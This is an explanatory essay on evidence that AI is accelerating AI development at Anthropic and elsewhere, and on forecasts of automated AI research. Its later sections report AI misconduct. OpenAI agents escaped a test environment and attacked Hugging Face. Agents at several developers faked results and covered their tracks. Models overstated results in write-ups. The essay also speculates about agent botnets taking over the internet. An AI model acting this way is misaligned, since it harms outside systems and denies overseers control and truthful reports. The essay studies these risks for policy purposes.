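If AI made the tasks that fill half of research time ten times as fast, research as a whole would go 1.8 times as fast. Even if those tasks took no time, output would only double, because the other half would remain. Faster coding, for example, doesn't shorten a training run that occupies a company's chips for six weeks. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that ten quick experiments can still produce nothing worth keeping.

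The maximum speed-up depends heavily on the share of work that stays slow. If the share of research time that AI can't reduce falls from half to a tenth, the maximum rises from 2 times to 10 times. Researchers can also work around a bottleneck. When code is easy to produce but chips are scarce, they can test more ideas on small models or write software that uses each chip more efficiently.

Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff each merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. In a note METR (2026) published in July, Thomas Kwa considered what this would imply if researchers used to spend half their time coding and their progress was strictly limited by the rest of their work. Even with instant coding, they would have only twice as much time for that other work, and so would need only twice as much code. Since Anthropic's staff produced about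 eight times as much, either the extra code partly replaces other kinds of work or much of it isn't very useful.

Kwa leans towards the first explanation. Using a standard economic formula that gives coding and other work equal weight, he estimates that each researcher's output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. His estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. But progress also depends on chips. Under a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, multiplying researchers' output by 2.8 makes overall progress about 1.8 times as fast (2.83^0.55).

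Kwa's colleague Nate Rush disagreed, replying that AI might use 1.5 times as many lines for the same job and that about half the code might have very little value. That would leave about 2.7 times as much useful code, and Kwa's formula would then give only 1.6 times as much output. Anthropic also wrote in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

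### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measurements, got a much more direct look at progress inside Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff examined whether the company's progress had accelerated and how much of any acceleration came from AI. Anthropic showed them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, staff surveys, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees.

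Anthropic limited this access by ruling out some sensitive interview topics and, in a few cases, withholding information. METR worked from records and conversations, and according to Brinsa it neither requested nor received the chance to try the unreleased models.

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that, by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and the team disagreed internally.

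The main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani quote METR as saying that Anthropic seems to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

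Unreleased models account for part of this result. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, and METR calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's previous published estimate was about 1.7 and that the newer internal models raised it to 1.9.

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate because it covers error in each model's score, but not the choice of which models to include or how to build the scale. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

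The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Part of the gap may exist because Anthropic progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which METR lists as a possible reason for overestimating the acceleration. The 1.4 figure is more relevant to the claim that AI as a whole is accelerating. But METR had inside access only to Anthropic, so the true figure could be higher if other developers have strong unreleased models.

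A single jump followed by a moderately faster trend would look similar. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in a LessWrong forum post, *dprkay's Shortform*, and found that a jump at Claude Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fitted the data quite well. METR's evidence does count against a jump with no change in the trend.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Companies were already increasing training compute quickly before late 2025, so it could explain an acceleration in AI progress only if its growth had sped up. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This finding doesn't cover the chips that companies also need to run experiments.

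METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, for example, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. The estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. One employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up.

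Another researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI assistance they try far more of them. Most of the benefit METR heard about came from AI doing part of the work on research that people had chosen. According to a summary by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, METR thinks AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. But METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

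METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It therefore sees a significant risk that progress will accelerate further. This part of the assessment bears most directly on the returns parameter, since strong diminishing returns would make the feedback loop fade. It is also one of the less certain parts, because METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in its conclusion.

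The headline estimate of a doubling may be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently and AECI gains have sometimes understated gains in real-world impact. But the AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers a computer or model can grade, and METR may have given too little weight to causes other than AI, so the estimate could also be too high.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

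METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material.

Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish also called the details commercially sensitive. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought publishing what was driving the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap".

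That reason has some force, because if rivals copied whatever made Anthropic faster, the acceleration would spread. But it is also a convenient reason for a company that was about to sell shares to the public, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the hidden material would have helped a competitor. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

Mowshowitz infers from the redactions that the case for acceleration is stronger than METR could publish. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. METR has some independence because it is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though the companies give it access and free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid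 Slowdown Calls*. Mowshowitz says the METR team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the finding.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports discuss, among other dangers, what could happen if its models automated AI research. In August 2026 the company wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code Anthropic merged into its production software.

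The private version of the report, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa writes that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

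The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because developers attach safety rules to thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the larger assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that, from her reading of METR's findings and Anthropic's safety policy, the company seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

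METR had been more critical of the previous report, from February 2026, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests, but thought the evidence in the report was inadequate to support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and its summary of the results counted one missing response as a negative one. The report also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research long before automating all of it.

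That omission had become important by November. If a company watches only for full automation, its pace of progress could double without triggering any alarm.

### Why feeling 12 times as productive is weak evidence

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than METR does. In informal Slack polls, where people voted with emoji reactions, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. According to the Indian Express, this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

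People can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced software developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed on a random selection. Afterwards they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had added 19%, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so the trial is weak evidence of how much AI helps now, but it is still a good reason to distrust estimates that nobody has checked against measured times.

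Even an accurate estimate of how much AI speeds up work can overstate the value it adds, because people use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that they would not otherwise have bothered with. METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in a survey published in May. For example, a researcher who uses AI to make a set of charts in ten minutes instead of two hours has done that task 12 times faster, but has gained very little if the charts were barely worth ten minutes.

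Claims about productivity also need a clear definition. Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked whether the company would value its AI tools as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, without AI and without burning out. The speedup would have to apply to meetings, thinking and writing as well as code. Redwood thought a gain that large very unlikely.

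The polls are still useful, because if the same people's answers to the same kind of question double, something has probably changed, even if the number 12 is far too high. A 12-fold gain on some tasks is also compatible with METR's estimate for the company, since by the bottleneck formula, making half of research 12 times as fast would speed up the whole by only about 1.8 times.

### Can AI do the research alone?

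Epoch AI tested a harder skill in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published on 7 October 2026. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task. They had already learned about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it. The same problem will affect any test that uses a published discovery, since each new generation of models may have learned the answer during training.

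In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on two research questions whose answers nobody had published. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are a very small sample, but the outcome resembles that of METR's November tests, where models could complete long technical tasks but did not design a single useful evaluation.

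The gap Naam found between benchmarks and real research at OpenAI and Google suggests the same conclusion. He had little comparable data from Anthropic, which has released less detail, so his finding does not directly contradict METR's.

### How a failed inventor can speed up a laboratory

Epoch AI examined whether a model could make a discovery by itself, while METR looked at a company whose researchers supply the ideas and use AI to test them. Suppose a team can try 50 ideas a year and one in ten works. If AI lets the team try 100 ideas of the same quality, the team makes ten discoveries instead of five, even though AI came up with none of the ideas. Researchers probably try their best ideas first, so doubling the attempts would bring somewhat less than double the discoveries.

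The models and budgets differed too. Anthropic's staff had unreleased models that outsiders could not test, and a frontier developer can spend far more on computing power for its own AI agents than the few thousand dollars spent in Epoch AI's experiment. Some of the gap between the two findings may therefore reflect a few months of AI progress. That may not explain the whole gap, because inventing a method and implementing one are different skills, and models have improved much faster at work that a computer can grade.

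The AECI consists largely of well-specified tasks. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast on these tasks while improving more slowly at choosing research questions or noticing that a promising result is wrong. A model would need those skills to take over the parts of research that people still do.

AI is probably already speeding up AI development, at least at Anthropic, but the evidence does not show that the feedback loop can sustain itself. If r were 0.5, outside investment and feedback together would also double the pace of progress, which would then stop accelerating. One year of faster progress is too short to distinguish that from the start of a runaway. METR's failure to find strong diminishing returns is a reason to take a runaway seriously. Models that could pass a test like Epoch AI's without having seen the answer would be a stronger reason, because they could begin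 to supply ideas as well as code, and a smaller share of research would have to wait for people.

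## What do forecasters expect next?

METR's findings at Anthropic led several forecasters to bring their dates forward by years. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expected AI to be able to take over AI research in 2027. Six months earlier, a panel of experts had given 2050 as its median date for AI that outperforms most professionals. The forecasts concern different milestones, but that explains only a little of the gap.

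### Four milestones

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. It forecasts three milestones:

- An automated coder is an AI so useful that its developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A superhuman AI researcher is an AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI.
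- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events. The milestone in its surveys is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a commercially available AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI must cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

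Outperforming a 90th-percentile professional is easier than matching the top experts, so in that respect the institute's milestone should come before the AI Futures Project's third milestone. The institute's conditions on price and availability could delay its milestone, but probably not by 20 years.

### Extending a trend

The simplest forecast extends the past trend, but the result depends heavily on the doubling time used. At METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, a time horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year (2^(12/7)). At four months, which is closer to the recent trend, it grows eightfold (2^(12/4)). Starting from the 16 hours that METR gave as a minimum for Claude Mythos Preview, the time horizon would reach about 52 hours after a year at the slower rate and 128 hours at the faster rate. After two years, it would reach about a month of full-time work at the slower rate and about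 six months at the faster rate.

Progress may return to the slower trend once developers can no longer scale up reinforcement learning so quickly. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If so, progress should slow when spending growth does. But returning to the slower trend would not undo the earlier gains. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, horizons are about 11 times as long as if they had doubled every seven months.

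In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved director Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, the group was less happy with basing forecasts on time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need. It also began extending trends in AI company revenue and coding uplift (how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers). All three methods gave similar dates, and the group's forecasts became slightly earlier.

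The uplift method assumes that the gain above normal speed (uplift minus one) doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so an automated coder would arrive around May 2028. With the 3.5-month doubling time suggested by surveys of Anthropic's staff, it would arrive around November 2027. If current uplift is only 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, it would arrive in spring 2030 with the five-month doubling time.

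Kokotajlo was somewhat encouraged that the three methods agreed. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be.

### Modelling the feedback loop

A straight extrapolation leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up its own development even more, so the AI Futures Project also simulates that feedback loop. Its November forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), combined the simulation with several simpler methods. In the table, "research taste" means skill at choosing which experiments to run.

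| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extending the automation of research tasks at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of a software feedback loop | some time in 2027 |
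| The group's full model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The forecasters all concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. A superhuman AI researcher could presumably write code, so the new forecast also moves the expected arrival of an automated coder up to 2027 or earlier.

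The February date comes from a questionable step. METR's estimates imply that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the model's probability of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. The forecasters kept only the simulated futures that matched the speed-up and looked at when a superhuman researcher appeared in them. This is reasonable if the model is sound and METR's estimate is right. But such a low probability may mean that one of them is wrong, and METR itself would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of only 1.3 times. The forecasters also examined possible flaws in their model but reached no strong conclusions.

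Others, such as Zvi Mowshowitz, read METR's report more cautiously. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. By contrast, Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) called that timing an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away.

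### Asking many people

Pooling many people's judgements avoids dependence on one model. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median date was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts, who gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

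The assumption that AGI will arrive this century makes the headline date earlier than it would otherwise be. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century and half of that chance falls before 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%. If a quarter of it falls before 2039, the overall chance by 2039 is about 20%.

The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May, six months before METR's report on Anthropic, so some members may since have changed their minds. Their answers about time horizons are hard to reconcile. The median expert expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 but gave only even odds of eight hours by 2030. Growing from 3.4 to 8 hours takes about 1.2 doublings, which over three years would mean a doubling time of about 29 months, several times longer than any METR has measured. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, and the public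 by 2037.

Experts also disagree widely, and a median doesn't show much of the variation in their forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of that variation came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### What developers expect

The people building AI expect much faster progress than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared surveys of Anthropic's staff and of US adults, and found that 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of the public. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own job by then. ITHome's *Anthropic 内部调查* reports that the median staff member thought AI could do 95% of the work of developing a new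 AI model by the end of 2030. That is close to full automation, but three years later than the AI Futures Project expects.

In August surveys of 1,334 Anthropic staff and 10,980 US adults, about a quarter of each group thought existing AI could already design, run and publish a scientific study like a qualified professional, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. But nine in ten staff expected AI to manage this by 2027, against 38% of the public. This suggests that inside knowledge of today's models is not the main reason the groups' forecasts differ. The staff may understand the pace of progress better, or they may have absorbed the optimism of a company whose value depends on it. Public expectations are also shifting. In a September survey, 44% of the public expected a Nobel-level discovery, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More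 Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*.

Anthropic has also predicted, as a company, that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave it some credit for committing to a prediction but called the prediction unlikely to come true. Google has been vaguer. The Random Archivist's *2027* reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October that he expected recursive self-improvement to speed up the company's AI development further over the next 12 months. OpenAI publishes measurements of its own research acceleration but cautions against taking them as a sign that it intends to pursue full recursive self-improvement.

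### The track record

In mid-January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the best 50% time horizon, then about five hours, would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already looked much too conservative.

On her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), she raised her guess to more than 100 hours and explained why horizons might soon jump. A team can divide a month-long software project into parts, but can't usefully split an hour of debugging. An AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might therefore handle much larger projects by giving the parts to copies of itself. She doubted that this would work fully, because dividing up a six-month project well might take two months.

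METR's tests cannot yet show whether 100 hours was a better guess. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's capability index, which Naam reproduces, gives 30 to 40 hours for the strongest available models.

Forecasting panels have also underestimated AI progress, especially in mathematics. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would achieve gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). In the panel that Murphy and colleagues described, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. About a year later, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196*. The panel also expected the best 80% time horizon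 to be 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026, but METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos in May, before the survey had closed.

Other forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled reasonably compelling arguments that the 50% time horizon would reach eight hours by August 2025. METR's revised estimate for GPT-5, which was released that month, is under four hours. In 2026, Greenblatt underestimated the pace instead. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic.

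*AI 2027*'s predictions have a mixed record. Those for mid-2025 came true about a month late, according to *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025). When its authors first graded the scenario, they put overall progress at 65% of the predicted pace, but the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that the uplift to AI research was only 17% of what they had predicted. By August 2026 they put overall progress at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace and acknowledged that China had not consolidated its AI projects as the scenario described. They later concluded from METR's report that the uplift was five months ahead of the scenario.

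Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress on tasks that a computer can check, such as proofs and well-specified code. They have had more trouble predicting how much those abilities speed up real work. Naam calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates the length of real research tasks AI can now complete by a factor of more than 100. This matters because the AI Futures Project's date depends on AI's ability to do real research, including choosing what to study.

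### Can restraint wait until forecasters agree?

Forecasters may not agree on when AGI will arrive until it is too late to act. Expected dates moved earlier in early 2025, were pushed back later that year, and moved earlier again in early 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the November forecast, moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027 after a single report. Governments and companies can't negotiate and dismantle agreements as quickly as forecasts change.

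Even someone who thinks the AI Futures Project is probably wrong has reason to prepare. A person who gives its view a 25% chance of being right, and otherwise expects no superhuman AI researcher before 2030, should still put the chance of one in 2027 at 12% or more. That is high enough to justify developing ways to slow AI progress, though not necessarily slowing it now. Mowshowitz suggests testing a plan against both possibilities, since it could fail if it needs several more years, or if it has no fallback and no such AI arrives in 2027.

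Forecasts can also guide policy even when forecasters disagree about dates. In a small pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what they would predict if AI systems achieved certain test results. People who disagree about when a result will come may still agree on what it would mean, and could agree in advance that it would trigger restraint.

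Several observations in 2027 could separate the views:

- **Progress outside Anthropic.** On a measure similar to METR's main one, OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress, according to Mother Jones. A sharp rise at OpenAI and Google would suggest a feedback loop across the industry, while a rise at Anthropic alone could be partly catching up.
- **Success on real research tasks.** In October, OpenAI's agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. If their overall time horizon keeps doubling about every five months, it will reach roughly 11 hours by October 2027. A superhuman AI researcher that year would probably require much faster growth.
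- **Research judgement.** Models would need to start designing evaluations that METR's staff find useful, or choosing research directions that pay off. If they improve only at checkable tasks, the case for 2027 becomes much weaker.
- **Progress when spending levels off.** If the growth of spending on chips and reinforcement learning slows and AI progress slows with it, spending was probably the main cause of the acceleration. If progress keeps speeding up anyway, AI's contribution to its own development is the likelier explanation.

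The AI Futures Project assumes in its forecasts that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If developers do, a lack of major AI advances in 2027 will provide little evidence about whether its dates were right.

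## Does faster progress raise the stakes of each release?

An AI that can automate AI research would be more dangerous in 2027 than an equally capable one in 2035 only if something that people would have had ready by 2035, such as a safety technique, a law or a reliable test, isn't ready in 2027. Whether acceleration raises the stakes of each decision to train, use or release a model therefore depends on whether such preparations can speed up along with the models.

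*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in distinguishing two kinds of danger. State hazard accumulates each month that a model of a given capability is in use. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far the frontier moves, regardless of speed. Covering the same distance at half the speed doubles the months of state hazard without changing the step hazard, which, taken alone, is an argument for faster progress.

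Slowing down can reduce risk by leaving more time for safety research. In Gan's model, each month of safety research produces knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later AI model, so going slower is safer if people learn enough in the extra time. Nobody has measured how much a month of research lowers the hazard.

### Testing takes time

Suppose a developer needs three months to test a model properly. If time horizons double every seven months, the best horizon grows 1.35 times during testing (2^(3/7)). If they double every 3.5 months, it grows 1.81 times, so the tested model is much further behind the frontier when the results arrive. To keep that growth to 1.35 times, the developer would have to finish testing in six weeks.

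Some tests can go that fast because a company can run automated benchmarks on more chips, but work that depends on people is harder to speed up. METR's review of Anthropic took about eleven weeks. In that time, a time horizon that doubles every 3.5 months grows to almost 1.7 times its original length.

This problem would disappear if AI accelerated safety work as much as it accelerates everything else. Amodei is hopeful about part of this because he thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal about how to build AI well. But when METR recently used AI models to help analyse what OpenAI's agents had done in the Hugging Face attack, the agents' own reasoning often swayed the models. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the analysis "very credulous", according to *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express. Until AI is as useful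 for checking models as for building them, faster progress will leave testers further behind.

### Larger steps or more frequent ones

Much of what a developer knows about a new model comes from how the last one behaved, and that evidence is less useful the more the two models differ.

Faster progress makes each new model a larger improvement on the last unless developers also release models proportionally more often. If the time horizon doubles every seven months and a developer releases a model every four months, each model's time horizon is about 1.5 times the previous one's. If the doubling time halves, the ratio rises to about 2.2. If the developer also releases models twice as often, it returns to about 1.5.

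By METR's estimates, models improved most from one release to the next when progress was slow. The time horizon rose from about two seconds for GPT-2 to 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, two generations later, an average of tenfold per generation. The steps from o3 to GPT-5, then to Claude Opus 4.5, and then to Opus 4.6 each raised it by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.3. Claude Mythos Preview may have been a bigger step, but a company can produce a big step at any general rate of progress by greatly increasing training compute.

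This is the weakest reason to think that acceleration raises the stakes. Frequent releases improve safety by making each step smaller, although they also leave the developer less time to study each model before starting on the next.

### Less time after a warning

Suppose models first show a worrying behaviour at one time horizon and become able to do catastrophic harm at eight times that horizon, three doublings later. People would have 21 months to respond if the horizon doubles every seven months, but 10.5 months if it doubles every 3.5 months. If a new leading model appears every three months, about seven would be released in that time in the slower case and about three in the faster one.

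More frequent releases could bring the number of models back up, but they can't restore the months that governments need to act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that Congress can take several years to act, and that even the early steps policymakers were then taking were at least a year behind AI's progress.

A long interval helps only if a warning comes and somebody acts on it. The events of the following month give some idea of how this works in practice.

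### The agent attacks of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment broke into Hugging Face's systems and attacked other outside systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the episode partly to misaligned behaviour that arose in training and evaluation, and discusses how far the company's safeguards covered internal tests. The damage was small, and Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents*, reported that the incident affected no OpenAI customer data.

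In *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI staff saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation run. In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) also found that the company missed or failed to act on several signs in the weeks before the breach. The agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told the public two days later, and published its full report on 26 August.

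Three months therefore passed between the first sign and the full account, the same length as the testing period in the example above. Although the company had the evidence in its own records, hundreds of agents went on to attack another firm.

Other developers had similar problems, though on a smaller scale than OpenAI's. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by faking results or covering their tracks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed smaller incidents of their own.

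These cases are good evidence that safeguards lag behind capabilities, but much weaker evidence that acceleration is the reason. METR's count of 44 incidents doesn't give a rate, so it can't show whether agents misbehave more often than they did a year earlier. Part of OpenAI's failure was that it didn't use a working safeguard in the test, which had little to do with the limits of safety science. The Western Journal's *OpenAI Program Escaped, Went on Hacking Spree, Exposed Other Company's Confidential Info* reports OpenAI's statement that the protections on its public models would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. A slower pace might have made staff less hurried, but better management might have done the same.

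Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think tighter controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, developers also need to train agents not to try to break out, and nobody has a dependable way to do that yet.

Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. A more capable group of agents with the same faults might hide its activity better or do serious damage the first time. This is a judgement about one possible future, but it points to a flaw in plans that rely on a series of increasingly clear warnings.

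### Six to twelve months

In September 2026, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He gave no calculation for this estimate. The general trend gives only a rough idea of how much stronger the agents might become. Over 6 to 12 months, the best time horizon would grow 1.8-fold to 3.3-fold if it doubled every seven months, and 3.3-fold to 11-fold if it doubled every 3.5 months. But time horizons don't measure the ability to spread through other people's computers, and there is no public measurement of how much more ability an agent would need to go from breaking into a few companies to holding the whole internet.

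Amodei's scenario also assumes that the agents stay about as misaligned as OpenAI's were and that nobody strengthens the defences, but OpenAI had already promised tighter isolation and more monitoring. However, the incident showed that large groups of agents can cooperate on an attack that no person ordered, which sceptics would once have found the hardest part of the scenario to believe. OpenAI also expects the problem to spread. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* quotes its statement that many outside models, including open-source ones, "will soon reach comparable capabilities".

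The trend Amodei warns about is well supported, but his dates are a guess. They are still worth planning for because a botnet on that scale would be very hard to remove once established.

### Danger before release

The agents in the July attack ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Constantin points out that European rules may not cover the model. A law that applies only once customers have access to a model would not have prevented the attack.

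Acceleration makes this gap between internal use and release more important, because the developer can use the unreleased model to help build its successor. The AI Futures Project interpreted METR's findings to mean that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. At that rate, a developer would make about ten months' worth of unaided progress in six months of internal use. By the time outsiders debate whether the first model is safe to release, the developer may have finished a stronger one.

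A model could also pass an undetected fault to its successor if it writes the training code or grades the answers that the successor learns from. The 2026 incidents don't show that this has happened, but developers would have trouble noticing if it did, especially when they rely on AI to review the work.

In June, Amodei proposed mandatory outside testing of large models for four dangers, including automated AI research, and a government power to block or reverse a model's release. By September he also wanted embedded evaluators to assess the training process itself, which would let them find problems much earlier. If AI is speeding up its own development, starting to use a model internally may matter more than selling it.

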